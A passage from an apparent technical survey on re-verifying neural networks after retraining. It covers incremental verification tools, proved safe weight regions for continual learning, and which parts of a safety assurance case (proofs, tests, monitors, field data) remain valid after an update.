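IVAN also removes poor splits from the old tree. It deletes the split and one of its halves, then moves the other half up into the split's place. Suppose the tree first splits on unit 1 and then, where unit 1 is off, on unit 4. Without the first split, the leaf "unit 1 off, unit 4 on" becomes "unit 4 on". The wider leaves still cover every possibility, so the smaller tree is a valid starting point, although its bounds may be looser.

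In the paper's worked example, the old proof has nine nodes, five of which are leaves. Verifying the changed network from scratch requires computing nine bounds. Reusing the leaves reduces this to five, as does starting from scratch with the better order of splits, and combining reuse with the better order reduces it to three.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on quantised networks, whose weights are rounded to 16 or 8 bits to make the networks smaller and faster. They also tested it after randomly changing every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows IVAN's speedup over verification from scratch. A number below 1 means IVAN was slower.

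| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% random change | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

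The gains come from a few hard problems. In the best case, IVAN cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28, only 14 of which needed a bound, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. On easy problems, storing the tree took slightly more time than it saved, but these problems were quick to solve.

None of these changes is retraining. Ugare and colleagues argue that even a random change of 2% alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does. If so, the results for retrained networks would be better than those in the right-hand columns. But some repairs move the weights much further than others, so an engineer would have to measure the gain for each kind of repair.

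Ugare and colleagues also mention ReluDiff, a 2020 method that bounds the difference between two networks' outputs. In the tiny network, raising w from 4.9 to 5.1 lowers the output by 0.2·h₂, which is at most 0.1. The old network's lowest output was 0.55, so the new one's is at least 0.45. This argument works only if the old proof left enough margin. The tree above proved a lower bound of only 0.05, which is less than the possible drop of 0.1.

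### When the old answer was a counterexample

In a retraining loop, the previous verification has usually ended in a counterexample, so there is no finished proof to reuse. But the search still produces a tree in which some leaves have proofs, one contains the counterexample, and others are unexplored because the verifier stopped early.

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use all three kinds of leaf. (This is a different team from the one that trained a language model on traffic rules.) Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, is a way of deciding whether any values satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints. Here the constraints describe the network and a violation of the property, so a solution is a counterexample. The researchers' tool, DeepInc, builds on the verifier Marabou and searches a changed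 network in this order:

1. It searches the leaf that contained the old counterexample.
2. It searches the unexplored leaves, starting with those that share the most on-off states with that leaf.
3. It rechecks the leaves that had proofs. For each one, it computes new bounds with a linear program and tests whether they still rule out a counterexample. If they don't, it starts an ordinary search from that leaf.

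If the old answer was a proof, only the last step applies.

The paper's example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and requires the output

y = 0.4·ReLU(0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1) + 0.6·ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂)

to stay below 0.3. Marabou's underlying method, Reluplex, proves the two cases in which the second unit is off. It then finds the counterexample (0.675, 0.05), where y is exactly 0.3, and never examines the case with both units on. After a small change to the weights, DeepInc finds a new counterexample in the same leaf almost at once. After a larger change, it finds none there and none in the unexplored case. Both old proofs pass the recheck, so the changed network has the property.

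Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks with seven properties. They changed every weight at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%, or changed only 10% to 50% of the weights. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half the total time. It was about 1.6 times as fast when the property held and about 42 times as fast when it didn't. Between 86% and 89% of the previously proved leaves passed without a new search, and this share hardly depended on the size of the change.

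The large speedup for counterexamples probably doesn't apply to successful repairs. The timing tests included no successful repairs, because every changed network got the same verdict as the original. In more than 90% of the cases where DeepInc found a counterexample faster, the new counterexample was in the same leaf as the old one. A successful repair removes that counterexample, so DeepInc has to go through the whole tree to obtain a proof.

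### Networks that keep learning in use

Some networks continue to learn after deployment, for example to adapt their predictions to a particular person. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, aim to re-verify such a network after every update, before anything relies on its output. They combine three methods:

- **Reused branches.** The verifier keeps the old division of the input set and recomputes the bounds for each part. It divides the set again only if the bounds become much looser.
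- **Interval networks.** The verifier replaces each weight with a range and computes bounds that hold for every weight in it. In the tiny network, the three old leaves prove the property for every w between 4.8 and 5. An update to 4.97 therefore needs no new bounds, only a check that the weight is still in its range. An update to 5.1 does need new ones.
- **Recomputing the last layer.** If training changes only the last layer, the verifier can store the bounds on the layer before it. In the tiny network, it would store the limits of h₁ and h₂ for each leaf and recompute only y.

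Wider ranges cover more updates but make the bounds looser. Wei and Liu set them to five times the largest change in a single update. A second process can prepare the next interval network while the current one is in use.

Their main test was a network that predicts a person's movements from recent velocities. It had four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer, and the verifier divided the input set into 250 parts. Over 100 updates, the largest change per update was about 0.0005. The averages were:

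| Weights that change | Method | Time | Share of inputs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 s | 93.7% |
| | Reused branches | 3.90 s | 93.7% |
| | Reused branches and interval network | 0.43 s | 93.1% |
| Last layer only | From scratch | 11.40 s | 94.4% |
| | Reused branches | 3.94 s | 93.7% |
| | Reused branches, last layer recomputed | 0.47 s | 93.7% |
| | All three methods | 0.12 s | 93.7% |

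The combined methods were about 27 times as fast as verification from scratch when all weights changed, and about 94 times as fast when only the last layer did. On an image classifier, reused branches and an interval network cut verification time from 75 to 8 seconds.

Wei and Liu estimated the last column by sampling inputs and counting how many lay in a part of the input set with a proof. About 6% did not, even when the verifier started from scratch, so none of these runs, however fast, proved the property for the whole set. To guarantee the property, a controller would have to avoid the unproved inputs, or the verifier would need more time. The speed gains also shrink when the weights change faster, because the network leaves its ranges sooner.

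### Searching the likeliest cases first

If the changed network breaks the property, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. IVAN's tree shows where to look, but IVAN doesn't rank the leaves by how likely they are to contain a violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues add this ranking in their tool Olive, described in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025).

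Olive ranks each case by its depth in the old tree and its old bound. A low bound means that the old network came close to violating the property there, or at least that the verifier ruled out a violation only by a small margin. Each split tightens the bounds, so a low bound deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real problem than one near the root, which may come from a loose estimate. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that needs no old proof because it builds this ranking as it runs.

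In the tree for w = 4.9, Olive would start with the leaf from 0.75 to 1, whose bound was only 0.05. This would be the right choice if retraining had raised w to 6.1, because the output at x = 1 would then be −0.05. In an example on Olive's project page, verification from scratch examines six cases before it finds a counterexample and IVAN examines three, while Olive finds it in the first.

Olive has a greedy version, which always takes the highest-ranked case, and a balanced version, which sometimes tries lower-ranked ones in case the old tree is misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 local robustness problems for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 15 changed networks came from quantisation and pruning, which removes the less important weights. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with a counterexample and about as fast on problems that ended in a proof. This is expected, because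 a proof has to cover every leaf, whatever order the verifier visits them in. Olive is therefore most useful in the early rounds of a retraining loop, when most networks still fail.

### Reuse on an unchanged network

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also presents a method called "incremental verification", but it solves a different problem. The method reuses work between several questions about one network whose weights stay fixed.

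Their verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of on-off states that it has shown to contain no counterexample. Suppose it has shown that no input in a region is a counterexample if it turns unit 3 on and unit 8 off. The verifier can then skip that combination in any smaller region inside the first. This reuse is sound only if the network is the same, the new input set lies inside the old one, and the old query covered every violation that the new one covers.

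Reusing conflicts can still help within a retraining loop. Elsaleh and colleagues took 680 verification problems from a loop that trains Lyapunov functions for a spacecraft docking controller. For the 491 problems that required splitting the input set, passing conflicts from each region to its parts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. The verifier has to discard the conflicts after the next retraining, however, because a combination excluded under the old weights may contain a counterexample under the new ones.

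Researchers at POSTECH, a Korean university, are trying to reuse similar facts when a network changes. *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a database of rules, for example, that if one unit is on and another is off, a third cannot be on. In October 2025, the team was still working on how to make the rules general enough to be useful, and the page reports no speed-ups.

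### When to start again, and what to check

Reuse depends on the old and new networks behaving alike in each case. After a large change, the old splits are in the wrong places, and the verifier has to work through them before it can make better ones. This made IVAN slower than starting over on four of the five networks after a random change of 10%. The size of change at which reuse stops saving time varies by network. IVAN was already slower on one network at 5% and still slightly faster on another at 10%. An engineer with a spare processor can run both methods at once and use whichever answer comes first.

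Reuse suits a loop that continues training from the current weights, as Muraro's did. If each round starts from random weights, as in Zavatteri and colleagues' loop, unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the next, so a tree of the first network's on-off states would help little in verifying the second.

IVAN, DeepInc and Olive all require the same architecture before and after the change. If an engineer adds a layer or removes units, the old tree refers to units that no longer exist or have a different role. A tree that splits only the inputs avoids this problem in principle, because its leaves still cover the input set of any network with the same inputs. But its splits may not suit the new network, and none of these studies tested such a transfer.

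A reused tree is only a plan for the new proof, however similar the networks are. Ugare and colleagues show that proving every leaf is equivalent to proving the property, provided the leaves cover all cases. Skipping even one leaf breaks this equivalence. With w = 6.1, the leaves from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 still pass, but the leaf from 0.75 to 1 contains every violation. A verifier that skipped that leaf because it had passed before would wrongly report the property as proved.

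The verifier may skip a calculation only where an old one already covers the new weights, as with an interval network or the leaf that w doesn't affect. Proving a whole region of weights safe before retraining extends this idea. A wrong rating or a poor order of splits can waste time but can't produce a false proof. However, if a bug dropped a case from the old tree, the new proof would lack that case too and could be false. An independent check should therefore confirm that the tree contains both halves of every split and that every leaf has a valid bound for the new weights. Even then, the new proof restores only the evidence for that property, and the engineer still has to renew the test results and the rest of the assurance case.

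## Limiting updates so that a proved property survives

An engineer can prove a property once for a whole region of weights instead of proving it again after every update. Any later training that stays inside the region preserves the property, whatever data or method it uses. Wei and Liu's interval networks also use ranges of weights, but only to check updates that training has already made. The main methods in this section restrict the training itself, which gives the network less freedom to learn.

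### A box of safe weights

Suppose a model has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs y = wx + b. The property is that y never exceeds 1. The current weights are w = 0.55 and b = 0.2, so the highest output is 0.75, at x = 1.

Now let w range from 0.4 to 0.7 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. Interval arithmetic puts wx between 0 and 0.7 and y between 0.1 and 1, so every model in this box has the property. During further training, the engineer moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. This step is called projection, and for a box it means clipping each weight separately:

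| Proposed weights (w, b) | Highest output | Property | Weights after clipping | Highest output after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.25) | 0.85 | Holds | (0.6, 0.25) | 0.85 |
| (0.9, 0.15) | 1.05 | Broken | (0.7, 0.15) | 0.85 |
| (0.8, 0.15) | 0.95 | Holds | (0.7, 0.15) | 0.85 |

Clipping prevents the violation in the second row, but it also blocks the harmless update in the third. The property holds whenever b and w + b are both at most 1, and a box can cover only part of that region.

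The shape of the box therefore affects which safe updates it allows. The current weights leave a margin of 0.25, which the upward ranges of w and b have to share. This box gives 0.15 to w and 0.1 to b. Giving the whole margin to w would let it rise to 0.8 and allow the update in the third row, but b could no longer rise at all. The engineer has to guess which weights the next update will need to change. In this example, the lower limits can be as low as the engineer likes, because reducing w or b can't push the output above 1. A box with equal room on both sides of the current weights would exclude some safe updates unnecessarily.

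### Locally invariant domains

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for such regions automatically. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weights that contains the current weights and in which every model meets a stated requirement. In their experiments, the requirement is a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, which is weaker than the properties discussed so far because a network with 90% accuracy may fail on any particular input.

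The search gives every weight a lower and an upper limit and then adjusts the limits repeatedly:

1. For each example, interval bound propagation computes limits on every class's score that hold for all weights in the region. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.
2. The method assumes the worst combination, which is the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others.
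3. It averages the resulting errors over all examples and compares the average, e, with the permitted error, δ.
4. It adjusts the region to maximise its size + λ·(δ − e). The number λ acts as a price for exceeding the permitted error and rises for as long as e is too high.

Suppose the correct class scores between 2.0 and 2.6 across the region of weights, and the only other class scores between 1.1 and 1.9. The network then classifies this example correctly for all weights in the region. If the other class's upper limit were 2.1, the example would count as an error, even if the network classified it correctly for every choice of weights in the region.

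Averaging the worst cases makes the computed minimum accuracy even more pessimistic, because each example can have different worst weights. If one of two images is misclassified only when w is high and the other only when w is low, the true accuracy never falls below 50%, but the computed minimum is zero.

Accuracy changes abruptly when an answer flips from right to wrong, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which changes smoothly. The final check uses accuracy itself.

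The largest region is not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a long search mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed nearly fixed. They therefore save several regions during the search, and later training can use whichever suits the new task best.

A few examples of the next task help much more. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary region. The researchers then used such examples to estimate which weights the second task would need and froze the other 82.5%, which left the useful weights more room to change. Accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs.

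With several tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of all the regions. If one task allows a weight w between 0.4 and 0.7 and the next allows 0.6 to 0.9, later updates must keep w between 0.6 and 0.7. The overlap can shrink until nothing more can be learned. One remedy is to keep some old examples and compute a new region around the current weights.

### Guaranteed and observed accuracy

The researchers tested the method on sequences of tasks and on classifiers that were moved from one data set to another. Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one after another. Split-CIFAR-10 does the same with ten kinds of objects. Observed accuracy is what the network achieved after training, and guaranteed accuracy is the computed minimum across all weights in the region.

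| Test | Weights that later training could change | Observed accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | A small convolutional network | Similar to methods without guarantees | A minimum for the earlier tasks |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | Only the classifier on top of an 18-layer network | Better than other methods when the task was to tell animals from vehicles | Below what the other methods achieved in practice on that task |
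| Hate speech, five new data sets | One linear layer | Sometimes slightly lower on the new data | A useful minimum on the original data set |
| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer | Similar to a method without guarantees, occasionally better | A useful minimum on the English reviews |

In the last two tests, a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the linear layer classifies the text from those numbers. The guarantee covers only this layer and requires the language model to stay frozen. Covering only one layer avoids the method's main technical weakness, since interval bounds become looser with every layer. In a deep network, the ranges within which the early layers can change may be so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen anyway.

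The extra computing time is modest for small networks. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, including 13 for the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

Developers who fine-tune a language model's own weights use looser limits. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that removes from each training step the directions that most affect the model's safety behaviour. The paper bounds how far a safety loss can drift, but this doesn't prove anything about individual answers. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists related methods, such as freezing the neurons that matter most for safety, and cites evidence that the directions for safety and usefulness overlap substantially. If so, it would be difficult to protect one without restricting the other, even with a proved region.

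### InterContiNet

InterContiNet, an earlier method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), places the box for each new task inside the box for the previous one. For each task, it first trains the weights at the centre of the box, as in ordinary training. It then starts with the widest ranges that fit inside the previous box and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy.

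In one experiment with images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. Setting the share to 95% guaranteed that accuracy on this task would stay at or above 0.95 × 95.3% ≈ 90.5% through all later training. Setting it to 5% guaranteed less than 5% accuracy, yet the network stayed above 90% on the task throughout the experiment. High observed accuracy is therefore not evidence of a strong guarantee.

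Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights, and learning without forgetting trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs.

| What the network has to do | Ordinary training | Elastic weight consolidation | Learning without forgetting | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, knowing the pair | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Decide whether a digit is odd or even | 64.6% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
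| Choose among all ten digits | 19.0% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% |

The guaranteed share was 80% or 90% in these tests, but only 10% on Split-CIFAR-10. Even a network with perfect training accuracy would be guaranteed only 10% accuracy there, whereas guessing between two classes gives 50%. InterContiNet's guarantees on that dataset are therefore of almost no use, although its measured accuracy reached 73%.

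Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that InterContiNet's boxes often shrank to almost nothing. They attribute this partly to numerical instability, and point out that InterContiNet's published learning rates range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. InterContiNet also can't use batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, because batch normalisation depends on running averages that later training can change unpredictably.

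### How many samples a guarantee needs

A minimum accuracy computed on a set of examples says nothing certain about new inputs. With a single test image, the region could be enormous and the guarantee still meaningless. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true one. For accuracy, the margin is

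√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of independent samples and β is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With β = 1%, the margin is 0.048 for 1,000 samples and 0.015 for 10,000. To guarantee 90% accuracy on new inputs, the computed minimum on the samples must therefore be at least 94.8% or 91.5%.

This calculation is valid only if the region was chosen without using the samples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the evaluation set is held out during training, but their published algorithm uses the same data to train the network and fit the region, with no separate set for the final check. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the computed minimum holds for those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality does not guarantee it for new ones.

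The search widens the region until the examples only just meet the requirement, so the region depends partly on quirks of those examples. The resulting error would probably be small with one adjustable limit, but with thousands the region can fit the examples closely. An engineer can avoid this by dividing the data into three sets, one to train the network, one to fit the region and one to check the region. A single check then covers every later update inside the region.

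If the engineer saves ten regions and wants to be able to use any of them, they have to divide the 1% by ten, which raises the margin for 1,000 samples to 0.059. The samples must also represent the inputs the network will receive in use. Wołczyk and colleagues compute their guarantees on the training set and acknowledge that differences between training and test data can weaken those guarantees.

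### Listing every dangerous situation

Sampling is unnecessary when all the relevant inputs can be listed. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to networks that choose actions in small grid worlds. In one game, where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the method lists every square from which some move leads into a hole. It then computes a box of weights within which the network chooses a safe move on all of those squares.

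The network gives each move a probability and takes the most probable one. If three of the four moves are safe, it is enough to prove that their combined probability exceeds 75%. The unsafe move then has less than 25% and at least one safe move has more, so the network can't choose the unsafe one. With k safe moves, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

The network then learned a second map with holes in different places. The averages over ten runs were:

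| Training on the second map | Dangerous squares on the old map with a safe choice | Games on the old map without a fall | Success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Inside the proved region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unlike the accuracy guarantees, this one holds with certainty if the list is complete and the network always takes its most probable move. It covers only safety. On the old map, the restricted network still reached the goal in 90% of games. The network also received a signal showing which map it was on, so it could learn to behave differently on each. In a second game without that signal, SafeAdapt again kept every choice safe and scored as well on the new task as unrestricted training. On larger lakes, its performance on the new map fell somewhat.

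The grid worlds are tiny, and such a list is impossible for a network with continuous inputs. The proof would then have to bound the inputs and weights together, as in the y = wx + b example, which makes the bounds looser and the safe region smaller.

### Attaching the proof to the network

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, start from ordinary proofs of properties. With each proof, they store the range that it established for every neuron. If the new weights still keep each neuron within its range, the proof remains valid, and a program can check this layer by layer. Their method, certified continual learning, has four steps:

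1. It draws a few inputs from each property's input set and adds them to the new training data, with the old network's outputs as labels.
2. It adds a penalty when a neuron leaves its stored range on such an input.
3. After training, it checks the ranges and tries to prove any property whose old proof no longer works.
4. If that fails, it changes the neurons' biases (the constants they add to their inputs) to bring them back into range.

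Suppose a neuron receives a value h between 0 and 2 and computes 0.5h + b. If its stored range is 0 to 1.5, the bias b must lie between 0 and 0.5. If training has raised b to 0.7, the method resets it to the midpoint, 0.25. If training has also raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, the output varies by 1.6 and no bias can keep it in the range. The method then calculates whether the range can be widened without invalidating the proof. If the upper limit could be raised to 2, a bias of 0.2 would keep the output in the range.

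Pham and Sun compared the method with ordinary retraining. For the ACAS Xu tests, they trained their own networks, then retrained 42 of them on encounters that require the opposite kind of advice from that required by the proved property. The image networks had to learn five new classes, and their properties were about local robustness around 25 images. None of the retraining in the table used the original data.

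| Networks | Proved before | Kept, ordinary retraining | Kept, step 1 only | Kept, full method | Accuracy, ordinary retraining | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Census income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The extra examples were enough for all but one network, which was from the ACAS Xu set. That network also needed its biases changed, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

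A retrained network can keep its proved properties and still lose accuracy. When Pham and Sun trained an MNIST network on one pair of digits at a time, all 25 properties survived four rounds of retraining, but accuracy fell to 34%. The network recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, because the properties concerned only images of 0 and 1. When retraining also included a fifth of the old training data, accuracy was 89.5% and the properties still survived.

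Unlike a proved region, this method can't guarantee success in advance. If it can't restore a property's proof, it drops the property from its list and continues. The engineer then has to decide whether to reject the update.

### Updating a model of the environment

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses "model" in a different sense, to mean equations that describe how a machine and its surroundings move, together with rules for controlling the machine. A verification-preserving model update changes the equations, the rules and the proof of safety together. For example, it can replace an unknown braking force with a measured value throughout, or add a disturbance to the equations and make the rules more cautious to allow for it.

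The engineer starts with several possible models, and the machine takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. When its motion contradicts a model, the machine discards that model. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by either 5 or 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2B), where v is the speed and B is the braking rate, so it needs either 40 or 25 metres to stop. The car must allow 40 metres until a braking test rules out the lower rate.

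This restricts the learner's actions and leaves its weights free to change. Even a badly trained network remains safe as long as the action filter works and one of the original models is accurate. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single model. The guarantee does not apply if none of the models is accurate. The filter must also stay in place, because nothing has been proved about the network's unfiltered actions. Anisimov and colleagues add that a filter can hide the fact that a network has lost its ability to act safely.

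### Protecting other properties during a repair

A proved region has to contain the current weights, so none can exist for a property that the current model violates. Anisimov and colleagues' algorithm first checks whether the original network is safe and stops if it isn't. But keeping the weights inside a proved region can preserve the properties that the model already satisfies while training repairs another one.

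Suppose the model y = wx + b must also never output less than 0.3. With w = 0.55 and b = 0.2, it breaks this second property at x = 0, where y = 0.2. Training can raise b to 0.3 without leaving the original box. The outputs then run from 0.3 to 0.85, so the model satisfies both properties. The verifier has to prove only the second, because the box already guarantees the first.

If the second property required at least 0.35, no weights in the box would satisfy it. The two properties would still be compatible, since w = 0.55 and b = 0.35 give outputs from 0.35 to 0.9. To reach such weights, the engineer can choose a box with more room for b, such as w from 0.5 to 0.6 and b from 0 to 0.4. Alternatively, training can go to the edge of the first box, at b = 0.3, and the engineer can compute a new box around those weights. The highest output there is 0.85, so b can rise by up to another 0.15.

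Moving from box to box this way preserves the first property at every step. The method needs no old training data if the property defines its own input set, as this one does. A minimum accuracy is harder to preserve because every new region requires examples of the old task.

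## Which safety evidence survives retraining

To show that a system is safe, developers build an assurance case that combines proved properties with tests, service records, data checks, runtime monitors and hardware checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. Retraining is such a change, but it affects some kinds of evidence much more than others.

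### An assurance case for a collision-avoidance network

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and it usually depends on assumptions.

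Suppose a network like those in ACAS Xu is already in service. The main claim in its assurance case is that it keeps aircraft acceptably safe from near collisions in the airspace where it operates. An engineer then finds that the network violates a newly written property and trains it further from its current weights, without changing its architecture. The table shows an invented assurance case for the old network and how retraining affects it.

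| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has Property 2 | Formal proof | The formula expresses the intended rule | Redo |
| It gives good advice in ordinary encounters | 10,000 simulated encounters | The encounters resemble real ones | Redo, without any cases used in training |
| It works in service | 3,000 recorded encounters without a near collision | Future traffic will resemble past traffic | Partial check |
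| It learned from correct examples | Audit of the training data | Training used only the audited data | The old audit stands, but the new data need their own |
| A monitor catches its remaining errors | Tests of the monitor | The monitor suits this network's errors | Redo if the monitor depends on the network |
| The onboard computer runs it correctly | Timing, memory and output checks | The aircraft carries the tested files and hardware | Partial check |

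**Formal proofs.** The retrained network needs a new proof, but the safety claim depends on more than the verifier's answer. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) splits a similar claim into three parts: the formula expresses the requirement, the check found no violations, and a successful check means that there are none. Expert judgement supports the first and third parts, and it remains valid after retraining as long as the formula and the method stay the same.

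Some proofs cover whole encounters between aircraft. The method in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses a verifier to find which advisories a network can give in each situation, then combines them with limits on how the aircraft can move. Retraining doesn't change those limits, so the conclusion about encounters still follows if, in each situation, the new network can give only advisories that the old one could. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. An update that respects the agreed limits on a component's inputs and outputs may need only local checks, but changing those limits can invalidate claims about other components.

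**Field experience.** The old network had no near collisions in 3,000 recorded encounters, so its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The engineer can replay the recordings with the new network. If its advice is identical throughout 2,940 of them, those outcomes still count as evidence. In the other 60, the aircraft would have flown a different path, so the recordings can't show how the encounters would have ended. On this evidence alone, the new network could fail in all 60, or 2% of encounters. Simulating those 60 can reduce the uncertainty, although a simulated outcome is weaker evidence than a real one.

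The data-quality records for the old data remain accurate, but they may cover only a small part of what the network has now learned from. In Zavatteri and colleagues' longest repair, artificial examples made up 93% of the final training set. The labels on such examples need a separate audit, and someone has to check whether the combined data still represent the situations in which the system will operate.

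**Runtime monitors.** A monitor that only checks whether a sensor reading is plausible doesn't depend on the network, so its test results still hold after retraining. Other safeguards are built for one particular network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes one for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS. The method compares each network with a reference table at every point of a grid and stores the points where the network is wrong. In use, the system checks this store first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. A retrained network may be wrong at different points, so the engineer has to rebuild the store. For HorizontalCAS, that means running 40 networks on 53,792 points each, which is feasible.

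If retraining keeps the same architecture, the computer performs the same operations, so the timing results normally still hold. The engineer still has to confirm that the aircraft carries the new weights and that the compiled program reproduces the verified network's outputs, because different weights can lead to different rounding errors. Memory use can also change. The VerticalCAS networks are correct at about 97.8% of grid points, and the system stores the errors at the rest, which take up nearly all of its 223 megabytes. If retraining lowered accuracy to 95%, the stored errors would more than double in size and roughly fill the 512 megabytes that Christensen and colleagues give for a current flight computer.

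### Independent evidence

Training against a verifier doesn't weaken the final proof, even after many rounds with the same verifier. A sound proof covers every input in the specified set, so a network can't pass verification by learning the correct outputs for only a few known inputs.

Tests are different because they are used to estimate how a network behaves on untested inputs. Suppose a network fails 100 of 10,000 random tests, and the engineer trains it on those 100 until it scores 100%. The network may have memorised the 100 cases, so the test set no longer gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. The same is true of a falsifier's counterexamples once the network has trained on them. A fresh search is better evidence, but training against one falsifier may remove only the violations it tends to find, so it is sensible to use a different search method for the final check.

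Choosing between networks can also weaken test evidence, even if nobody trains on the tests. Suppose an engineer produces 20 retrained networks that each fail in 5% of encounters. Each has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 random tests. If the networks fail independently, the chance that at least one passes all 60 is 61%. Reporting only that network's 60 successes would make it look much safer than it is. To keep the chance that any of the 20 passes every test below 5%, the engineer would need to test each one about 117 times.

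Li and Chen (2026), in *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, argue that a statistical guarantee applies to the experiment that produced it, including how someone chose what to test. They show that a published theorem fails to account for this choice. The theorem covers scores that each average at most 1, and it allows the user to pick one after seeing the data. In the case Li and Chen examine, it implies that the chosen score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 120. They construct 256 such scores so that each time, a random one reaches 255.7 while the others stay near zero. A user who picks the highest score therefore gets one above 120 every time.

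A sound proof remains valid even if the network was retrained until it passed verification, but repeated attempts raise the chance that a bug in the verifier will let a faulty network through. If the verifier wrongly passes one faulty network in 1,000, a loop that produces 50 faulty networks has almost a 5% chance of stopping at a false proof. Checking the final network with a second, independently written verifier reduces this risk.

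Even a sound and independent proof may cover too narrow a property. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that the usual ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time. One requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Avoiding a collision takes a series of suitable advisories.

Bak and Tran started from near collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet. They worked backwards one second at a time to find encounters that end this way. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings, and made the rounding finer until they found near collisions that also occur without it. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately and an intruder that flies straight. Proving the single-advisory properties again after retraining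 would not rule out these near collisions.

### Regression outside the specification

Retraining can also make a network worse in situations that no property covers. Average accuracy may hide such a regression, as in this invented comparison of two networks on the same 10,000 encounters:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network right** | 9,600 | 80 |
| **Old network wrong** | 150 | 170 |

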